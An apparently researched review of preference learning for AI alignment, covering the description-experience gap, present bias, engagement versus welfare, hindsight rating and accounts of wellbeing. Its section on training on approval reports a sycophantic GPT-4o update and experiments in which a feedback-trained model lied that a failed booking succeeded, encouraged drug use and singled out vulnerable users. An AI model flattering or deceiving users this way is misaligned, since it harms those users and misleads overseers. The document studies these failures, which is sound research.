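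A smoker's revealed, stated and considered preferences can differ. Buying a packet reveals a preference for cigarettes. But in an American survey that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year but started again. For many of them, the stated preference is probably closer to the considered one.

### Why choices can mislead

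Gabriel points out that everyday choices provide little evidence of what people would want in rarely observed situations such as emergencies. A lack of options can also lower people's expectations. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known little but misfortune may come to accept it, and so ask for less than they would in better circumstances.

Some apparent choices are really inattention or procrastination. Beshears and colleagues describe four American companies that changed whether new employees joined the company retirement plan by default. After six months, 25 to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96% when they were enrolled automatically. Anyone who treated participation as a preference would draw opposite conclusions about similar workers.

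People learn from experience to avoid some mistakes if feedback comes often. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes them a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. People don't get this kind of practice with rare disasters, and they seem to learn little from disasters that happen to others. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing collapsed, employees lost the retirement savings they had put into company shares, yet workers at other American firms hardly reduced their holdings in their own employers.

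### Why words can mislead

Economists have traditionally distrusted answers to hypothetical questions because the answers have no consequences for the people who give them. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. People may also answer to please the questioner or to look good, although Beshears and colleagues observe that the wish to make an impression also affects what people do.

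Beshears and colleagues still think that what people say deserves some weight, partly because questions can cover situations that choices can't. A researcher can ask a diner how many courses she wants four hours before the meal, when no dessert is in sight. Similarly, a healthy person can say what they would want an assistant to do if they ever described chest pain as indigestion. Answers can also help researchers judge which choices to trust. Investors who picked cheap index funds were more confident in their decision than those who picked expensive ones.

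### Seatbelts

In the 1970s, few American motorists wore seatbelts, although most knew that belts reduced injuries. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, attributed this to the tiny risk of each trip. About 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Every safe trip therefore rewarded unbelted drivers by sparing them the trouble of buckling up. These drivers were like a reinforcement learner that gets a prompt reward at every step but no information about the event that matters most.

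Taken at face value, the behaviour of drivers who don't wear seat belts implies that they place a low value on their lives. Suppose that a belt prevents half of all deaths and that the bother of wearing it is worth 5 cents. The belt then reduces the risk of death by 1 in 7 million per trip, so a driver who leaves it off appears to value their life at less than 0.05 × 7,000,000 = $350,000. But the same person may wear a belt in their own car and not in a taxi. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs* suggests that they may lack the habit in taxis, or that a short trip on busy city streets doesn't seem very risky. A lower risk could justify part of the difference, but habit couldn't justify any of it unless people valued their lives more when driving.

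What people say about seatbelts depends on how the risk is described. Slovic and colleagues divided 79 people, mostly students, into two groups. One group read the odds for a single trip. The other read the odds for 40,000 trips, roughly 50 years of driving, over which the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury about 33%. Only 10% of the first group expected the information to change their use of belts, while 39% of the second group expected to wear them more. Yet the trade-off is the same for both groups. Over 40,000 trips, the inconvenience, valued at 5 cents a trip, adds up to $2,000 and the reduction in risk to 0.57%, and dividing the first by the second again gives about $350,000.

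The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the first group also read that seat belts were unnecessary, while the second group read that they were important. When participants later saw both arguments, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing. This later judgment is better evidence of a considered preference than either group's first answer, but Slovic and colleagues couldn't be sure that anyone would go on to wear a seat belt.

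### Pay for dangerous jobs

Economists also estimate the value of avoiding death from wages. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar but safer one and adds 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk of death. Ten thousand workers then accept $10 million between them for one expected death. Economists call this ratio the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk of death

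A survey can produce the same ratio by asking how much people would pay to reduce their risk by a given amount.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes serious problems with both methods. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways that researchers can't observe. If $600 of the extra pay in the example compensates for noise and night shifts, the value falls from $10 million to $4 million. People who take dangerous jobs are also not typical, and people in general are bad at evaluating small changes in risk. If the workers in the example believe the extra risk is 1 in 20,000, half the true figure, their real valuation is $20 million, twice what the standard calculation gives.

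Surveys have the same problem with small numbers. Someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000 appears to value a life at $10 million, but if they would pay the same for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, the figure becomes $100 million. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that methods based on choices aren't automatically better than methods based on words. To avoid probabilities in their own survey, they asked roughly 3,000 Americans to choose between pairs of complete life stories with different incomes and ages at death, and gave a language model the same stories. The answers show how people trade money against years of life, but are weaker evidence of how they would weigh a small chance of dying tomorrow.

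### Stated odds against sampled outcomes

In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether people treat a rare event differently when they read its odds than when they learn them from experience (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). Their opening example is a childhood vaccine. Parents can read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors know the same figures, but they have also vaccinated many children and have seldom seen either problem.

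The experiment involved 100 students at the Technion in Israel and six choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press drew one outcome at random from that button's gamble, and students could press both as often as they liked before choosing one for a final draw. Each student made three of the six choices, so 25 students in each group made each one. All the students played their chosen gambles for real money, at 2 cents a point.

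| Option with the higher average | Other option | Chose the higher average after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
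| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the students who read the odds did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the second problem. This difference between choices from stated odds and choices from sampled outcomes is called the description-experience gap.

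The main reason was that students stopped sampling early. They typically drew 15 times, about seven or eight from each button. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues also found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half only 59%, which suggests that recent outcomes counted for more.

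The third problem is the closest to a safety decision, because its rare outcome is a large loss. All 12 students who encountered the loss less often than expected chose the gamble that could produce it, compared with 6 of the 13 who encountered it at least as often as expected.

### How big is the gap, and is it only ignorance?

The original experiment was small, and its average of 36 points is unusually high. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined studies with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on how they measured it. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points and widened as the rare event became rarer. It was much smaller when both options were risky. The largest cause of the gap was that people drew small samples.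 When they decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

Fox and Hadar (2006) argue in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory* that small samples explain almost all of the original result. If 100 people draw eight times from each option in the last row of the table, about 73 will see only zeros from the better option and at least one 3 from the other. To them, the choice looks like one between nothing and a chance of 3. If they choose the 3, an observer can't infer how much they would like to win the prize of 32, because they don't know it exists.

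Fox and Hadar then replaced the true odds with the frequencies that each student had seen. Most choices now fitted prospect theory, a standard psychological account of risky choice in which people give low probabilities too much weight. In their own experiment, 46 students judged their samples accurately, even though the samples were unrepresentative. The students' estimates of the odds had a median correlation of 0.97 with the frequencies they had seen.

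Other studies suggest that the sampling problem doesn't explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues collected experiments that reduced or removed the problem, for instance by making everyone draw 100 times. The gap still averaged 14.8 points, though individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. These experiments used a different mix of problems, so their average isn't comparable with the overall 9.7. People might give more weight to recent outcomes, which could explain part of the remaining gap, but of 21 studies that tested for this, ten found it, nine found no effect and two found the opposite.

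Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes in one experiment: unrepresentative samples, attitudes to unknown odds, how people receive the information, and imperfect memory. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap on their own. In a statistical model of the choices, a mixture of the other causes appeared to produce a smaller gap. People also generally appeared to give rare events too much weight in this model, even when they learned about them by sampling, as long as the samples were representative.

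Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* reports a result that is harder to attribute to ignorance. Participants chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and they knew these odds from the start. The share who took the risk rose from 49% before they saw any results to 65% after five rounds with feedback. Both options have the same average loss, so neither choice is a mistake, but a few harmless outcomes evidently changed how people responded to odds they already knew. Small samples therefore seem to explain most of the gap, and the rest is probably real but of uncertain size.

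### What a learning system would infer

None of these experiments trained an AI system, so their implications for value learning are inferences. Records of behaviour will tend to understate rare harms, because most people have never experienced them. Answers to described scenarios may overstate them, because people tend to give too much weight to low probabilities they read about.

Methods that learn from behaviour usually allow for random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality. For two options, it gives the Bradley-Terry formula, with each option's reward replaced by its expected utility times β, a number that measures how consistently the person picks the better option. In the last row of the table, 64% of readers chose the better gamble, which gives it an advantage of ln(0.64/0.36)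 = 0.58 on this scale. Only 12% of samplers chose it, a disadvantage of 1.99. A method that assumed everyone knew the odds would infer that the two groups wanted opposite things. Adjusting β wouldn't help, because it changes how random choices are but never makes people choose the worse option more often than the better one.

The health assistant shows how much the two kinds of evidence could differ. If 1,000 users each had 1,000 conversations with the polished assistant, about 905 of them would never have a critical conversation, so they would see only its better everyday answers. If each user then chose an assistant based on their own experience, about 905 would choose the polished one and 95 would choose the other. A user would need almost 7,000 conversations to have an even chance of at least one critical conversation. Yet all 1,000 users together would experience about 100 critical errors,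 enough to estimate the average loss of 5 units per conversation to within about 10%. A developer would therefore learn more from records of what happened to users than from records of their choices.

Now suppose that the developer describes the risk to users instead. The usual formula for the weight that prospect theory gives to a probability p is

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

with δ at about 0.69 for losses. A 10% risk then counts as 17%, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 counts as 0.17%, about 17 times too much. The error that really costs 5 units per conversation would appear to cost about 87. This stretches the formula far below the probabilities that researchers normally test, so the figure is only an illustration.

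People also ignore some of the small risks they read about. In a farm management game that Slovic and colleagues describe, players could insure against hazards with known odds. Every hazard had the same expected loss and the same premium. But 73% insured against a 25% chance of a small loss, and only 33% against a 0.2% chance of losing the whole farm. Reading about a rare event can therefore make people worry too much or too little.

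Slovic and colleagues suggest that people react strongly to the risk of nuclear accidents because they have no direct experience of safe reactors and depend on media that report breakdowns more than uneventful days. They may then act as if the danger were greater than it is. So behaviour best shows how much people care about a harm when they have learned about it mainly from their own lives.

If Fox and Hadar are right that ignorance explains most of the gap, people may care about rare harms as much as they say they do. That would make behaviour a worse guide to their values, since a learner that treats ignorance as indifference will give those harms too little weight. A possible remedy is to find out what people believed when they chose.

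### Recovering considered preferences

Inferring people's values from their behaviour requires knowing their beliefs, because behaviour alone can't separate the two. A driver who values their life at $3 million but thinks a seat belt reduces the risk of death by only 1 in 70 million will leave it off. So will a driver who knows the true figure of 1 in 7 million and values their life at $300,000. Both expect a benefit of about 4 cents, which is less than the 5-cent bother of putting the belt on. The same behaviour also fits the absurd theory that people are trying to get what they want least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

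Beshears and colleagues propose six ways to estimate what people would choose if they made no mistakes, but most of them are less useful for rare events. Requiring people to make an active decision removes the effect of defaults, but people still don't learn the odds. Giving more weight to experienced people works for credit card fees, but hardly anyone has experience of fatal accidents. Averaging over many people works only if their errors roughly cancel, and the 905 users who have seen nothing go wrong all err in the same direction. People can state preferences about any event, but stated preferences have the problems already described.

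The other two methods look more promising. One is to model people's mistakes as well as their preferences, then remove the mistakes. This requires assumptions about which mistakes people make, and asking people what odds they had in mind would help to check those assumptions. The other is to rely on informed people. Brief instruction rarely changes behaviour. For example, a two-page survey explaining that employees were giving up free money from their employer didn't persuade them to join the retirement plan. Years of training have more effect, but the vaccine example suggests that even doctors may discount a side effect they have never seen. Experts should be better guides when they work from pooled records rather than memory.

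### Beyond preferences

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong target for an AI system, however well it estimates them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences mix values with other signals, so an addiction can look the same as something a person truly wants. Gabriel adds that people sometimes want to harm others or control other people's private lives, and might still want to if they were fully informed.

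Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) applies this to healthcare. Nurses may emphasise care for the whole person, while physicians may emphasise accurate diagnosis, and averaging their preferences could hide the difference. But both professions accept principles such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' autonomy.

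Such standards have a practical advantage for rare events. A rule that chest pain needs urgent attention can be based on the records of many patients, and it applies to users who have never known anyone to have a heart attack. It also doesn't depend on whether users enjoy the advice.

However, somebody has to choose the standards, and Gabriel sees deciding who has the right to do so as a major difficulty. Beshears and colleagues are wary of authorities that claim to know what people really want. They would let governments advise citizens only where several measures of people's interests agree, and would leave citizens free to ignore the advice. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which favours richer models of values, acknowledges that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

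Standards also don't remove the need to weigh outcomes. An assistant that sent everyone with indigestion to hospital would do harm too. If a needless ambulance does 100 units of harm and a missed heart attack does 50,000, calling an ambulance is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 500. If the missed heart attack does only 5,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 50. A committee of doctors and patients that agreed on a threshold would be choosing between those values, even if it never wrote them down.

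## How do short-term and long-term priorities come to conflict in reward learning?

Even if a committee agrees on how bad a missed heart attack is, it must still decide how much a harm counts if it comes ten years from now. Reward learning can give such harms too little weight for three reasons. The algorithm may discount distant rewards until they hardly matter, the people it learns from may choose things they would have refused a day earlier, and raters usually score an answer before anyone knows its consequences. These problems need different remedies.

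### Discounting in the algorithm

Discounting compounds with each step, so a small difference in the discount factor has a large effect over long periods. Suppose an action causes a harm of 10,000 units 1,000 steps later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the harm counts as 10,000 × 0.99^1000 = 0.43 units. At 0.999, it counts as about 3,700. An agent with a factor of 0.99 would therefore cause the harm to gain half a unit today, while an agent with a factor of 0.999 would refuse to cause it even for 3,000.

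The effect of a discount factor also depends on how long a step lasts. If a step is a day, a factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of a harm one year away to 2.6% and that of a harm ten years away to practically nothing. If a step is a year, the harm ten years away keeps 90% of its weight.

Developers can set the discount factor closer to 1, but the agent then has to estimate a longer and noisier sum of rewards. If every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the return has a standard deviation of about 7 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.999, so estimating the average return equally well takes about ten times as many episodes at 0.999. For a language model, a higher factor may not help at all, because the training episode typically ends with the answer or the conversation, and what happens to the user afterwards has no weight.

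Human feedback may not reveal the right discount factor either. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that if people judge each step by its immediate reward, comparisons of single steps, the usual format for language models, contain no information about the discount factor. People would make the same choices whatever its value, so the developer has to pick one.

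### Present bias in the person

An agent with a fixed discount factor is at least consistent. If it prefers a small early reward to a larger later one, it has the same preference a year in advance and on the day. People often change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Economists such as David Laibson describe this with an extra factor, β, which reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now:

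value = present reward + β × (later rewards)

Suppose that a person multiplies the value of all future effects by β = 0.5, and that staying up late to watch videos brings 6 units of pleasure that night and 10 units of tiredness the next day. A week beforehand, both effects are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and the person decides against it. On the night, only the tiredness is in the future, so staying up is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 and the person does it. The video service's log includes the late night but not the earlier decision.

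A learner that explains this choice with an ordinary discount factor needs one below 0.6 per day, because 6 must exceed 10γ. It would then conclude that the person gives a harm one week away less than 3% of its full weight, when the true figure is 50%. Choices made in advance would reveal the mistake, but most logs contain only choices made on the spot.

### When more engagement means less welfare

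Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this conflict for online platforms. It divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and works as follows:

1. The reflective self decides whether to open the platform, knowing how the impulsive self will behave.
2. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Every item also costs W, the value of doing something else with the time.
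3. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
4. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. This is the content's "moreishness".

The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive self then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p). This gives

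engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows the results for W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

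A platform that measures only viewing would see steady progress as it made its content more moreish, or harder to stop watching, until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case, the level of moreishness that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. The platform in their model is trying to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want.

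Gripping content may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. If v in the example rises with p, from 3 to almost 4, welfare increases until p is about 0.55 and then falls. Viewing keeps rising until p is about 0.94, where the user sees nearly 20 items per visit and gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and welfare can favour different content only if the most engaging content is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. The second case can arise even when the viewer has no impulsive self. With W at 1, a single instructional video worth 5 leaves the viewer 4 units better off, while a series of five videos worth 1.5 each generates five times as much viewing but a gain of only 2.5 units. When no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement works almost as well as maximising welfare.

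A platform can't tell from the length of a visit whether a user is interested or merely hooked, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other evidence. The platform can survey users to check whether they are happier after longer visits. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the content is probably too moreish. The platform can also suggest a break and see who leaves, since a user who is still interested will carry on but one who is merely hooked may not.

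Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, found a similar conflict in a simulation. Each day, a recommender chose one of 1,000 videos for a user. The chance that the user watched to the end depended equally on how well the video matched their preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, matched their weaknesses. When the recommender had access to both and maximised completed views, users finished the video 77% of the time but ended up about 2.4 units worse off than if they had done something else. When it always chose the video the user would like best, users finished only 46% of the time but ended up about 3 units better off. The simulation shows that such a conflict is possible, not how common it is, because whether users gain or lose overall depends on the value that Gorman and Armstrong assigned to their time.

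### What people want to want

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied this conflict in Americans aged 18 to 24. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with those sources significantly more.

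This contrast partly reflects how Kim and colleagues chose their sample. They kept only people who had engaged with a type of low-quality news and then gave that type one coin or none. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this condition, but it was easy to meet, since an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins. After further dropouts, the analysis covered 20 people.

In interviews, these 20 participants each arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking even less than random feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01, Cohen's d = −0.669). Most participants put trustworthy sources near the top and included views from both political sides. Four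 built feeds much like the engagement ranking, two because they deliberately thought like a social media company and two because they couldn't tell which sources were reliable. Participants were choosing what they thought somebody else's feed should contain, which may differ from what they would enjoy or benefit from themselves.

One participant liked a conspiracy theory post once and then received a flood of similar ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that recommenders can't handle such cases without knowing people's preferences about their own preferences. A person may like something but wish they didn't, as with a guilty pleasure, or dislike something but wish they enjoyed it, as one of the two researchers does with mushrooms.

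Recommenders can change what people like, and those that maximise engagement have an incentive to do so, because predictable users are easier to serve. Some researchers have proposed penalising any change that wouldn't have happened naturally. Ashton and Franklin object that some changes are welcome, and that we can't identify which ones by analysing their causes. They suggest that a recommender should show people what it has inferred about them, let them correct it, and ask before recommending something likely to change their tastes. They admit that a recommender could still manipulate people's preferences about their preferences, and they don't know how easy that would be.

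Language models could make it easier to ask users about their goals. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose recommenders that take a user's goals in ordinary language and keep a profile that the user can read and correct. But they list modelling preferences robustly as an unsolved problem.

### Training on approval

Chatbots can have the same problem when their developers train them on users' ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

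OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated their effect.

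User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good, although none measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable user data, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

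Experiments with simulated users suggest that training a model on approval can produce harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. Although the model had already had safety training, it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users who couldn't see the error gave it a good rating. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

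The model could learn to do this selectively. In one test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and it learned to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else. A company that looked at average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. However, the descriptions of the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, and these traits may be harder to detect in real life.

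Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

One of the experiments also shows why looking further ahead isn't enough. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, then acted on the advice and came back to the conversation. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to play down the risks so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but whenever the reward is approval, an agent that gives weight to later rewards has a reason to influence what people will approve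 of later.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) also found some evidence in users' ratings of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Interactions with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", a risk of undermining people's judgement or control over their lives, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings reflect what users liked at the time and don't measure how things turned out for them.

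### Rating answers with hindsight

A rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the AI system's answer can influence that expectation. Training then rewards answers that make people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to break this link by showing raters the consequences first:

1. A customer asks a chatbot about several products, whose details only the chatbot can see.
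2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example by revealing whether the television really has the 8K resolution the customer needed.
4. A rater compares two such interactions, knowing how each one turned out.
5. The chatbot trains on these comparisons.

The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so exaggerating no longer improves its score. Another language model played the customers and raters during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. A purchase counted as −1 if the product failed to meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it counted as a number up to 1, with better prices giving higher values. Buying nothing counted as 0.

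| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they did not reveal that one chatbot was leaving its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot trained with hindsight also gave more truthful answers on general tests unrelated to shopping.

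These results come from an easy case, because a customer can find out at once whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long and complicated chains of cause and effect. Medical advice often works through such chains. The chatbot can't cause errors in the simulator, but if the simulator already predicts wrongly that a useless remedy works, training will still reward the chatbot for recommending it.

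Real outcomes avoid this problem. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to predict events that have already happened, while hiding all information from after the prediction date. The known result provides the reward without waiting. This is harder to do with advice, because advice changes what people do. Old medical records show what happened to patients who received the advice of the time, but not what would have happened if they had received different advice.

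### Judging the decision or the outcome

Feedback given in hindsight can also reward luck. Suppose a user's chest pain has a 1% chance of being a heart attack and, as before, a needless ambulance does 100 units of harm and a missed heart attack does 50,000. Recommending an antacid has an expected harm of 500 units, compared with 99 for calling an ambulance. But in 99 out of 100 simulated outcomes the user isn't having a heart attack, so a rater who sees one outcome at a time will nearly always prefer the antacid, even though it is the worse advice.

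Knox and colleagues describe two ways in which people might judge a short clip of behaviour. The usual assumption, which they call partial return, is that people add up the rewards received during the clip. The alternative is that they judge by regret, or how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. If nothing is left to chance, the formula is

regret = V\*(start) − [rewards received + V\*(end)]

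where V\* is the highest return the agent could still get from a given state.

One example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −1,000 and a scrape has a reward of −10. Partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip, is 0 for the first clip and −10 for the second, so it favours the first. Regret measures how far a clip falls short of the best result possible from its starting state, counting the value of the state it ends in. The first clip goes from a state worth 0 to one worth −1,000, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 1,000) = 1,000. The second starts in a state worth −10, because a scrape is the best result still possible, so its regret is −10 − (−10 + 0) = 0. Regret therefore favours the second clip.

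When chance plays a part, regret compares expected values, so a good decision followed by bad luck has no regret. In the chest pain example, the antacid has a regret of about 400 units even if the user turns out to have indigestion. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on partial return don't always contain enough information to do this.

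In a test of whether regret or partial return better describes human preferences, fifty people guided a delivery van around a grid, learned what each event was worth in dollars, and compared pairs of short clips. Regret predicted their 1,812 preferences better, and rewards learned with the regret model tended to produce better driving.

These participants had learned the rules beforehand. Judging by regret requires people to recognise a good decision, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less realistic when people lack expertise. For example, a rater who doesn't know that a heart attack can feel like indigestion will see nothing wrong with the antacid. *SP3O* (2026) therefore proposes a compromise in which people only need to understand what is likely to follow from the behaviour they are judging, not what the best possible behaviour would achieve.

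Researchers now use both models widely. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, on the grounds that people judge an answer against better ones they can imagine. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), using the wrong model may do less damage than it seems. If people judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the learned reward roughly measures how good each decision was, and maximising it still leads to the best policy. This may not hold in new circumstances, because a reward that identifies good decisions in one environment may not identify them in another.

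### Is it paternalistic to override present choices?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. This is a value judgement that behavioural data cannot confirm. The person who plans an early night may have forgotten how much fun a late one can be. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study saw social media as a place for fun rather than news, and another thought users should decide for themselves what is right or wrong. A company that decides which of its users' wishes are genuine also gains a great deal of power over those users.

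However, a system that maximises clicks also favours one of the two selves, the impulsive one. Lazar and colleagues argue that such systems already make it harder for people to direct their own attention. The charge of paternalism applies to some remedies more than others. The shopping chatbot trained with hindsight did better largely by telling customers the truth, and they still chose what to buy. Giving distant harms more weight in an algorithm's own decisions doesn't necessarily override anyone's choice either. The objection is strongest when people know the consequences and still choose what they had earlier planned to avoid.

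Letting people decide in advance addresses part of the problem. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term wellbeing. They compare it to a mentor or therapist willing to say unwelcome things, and avoiding paternalism is one of their three principles.

An optional mode still needs a rule for switching it off. Suppose the person who stays up late has turned on a setting that stops video recommendations at bedtime. If they can turn it off instantly, they will, because at that moment another late night is worth 1 unit to them. If the change takes effect only the next day, turning it off is worth −2 and they will leave it on. But on a night when the videos include a cup final worth 12 units, the same delay would leave them 2 units worse off, even judged by what they value on reflection.

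## Can wellbeing and health be measured well enough to train on?

Whether a late night leaves someone better off depends on what "better off" means. A developer who wants to train an AI system to improve people's lives has to define the term and then express it as a number. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and most available measures are more informative about large groups than about any one conversation.

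### Three accounts of wellbeing

In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is whatever is ultimately good for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

According to hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged this by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they believed it was real. If hedonism is true, life on the machine could be better than any other. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not just feel as if they had. A hedonist would want an AI system to measure how people feel from moment to moment, and would count the happiness of a user who falsely believed that a chatbot loved them as wellbeing.

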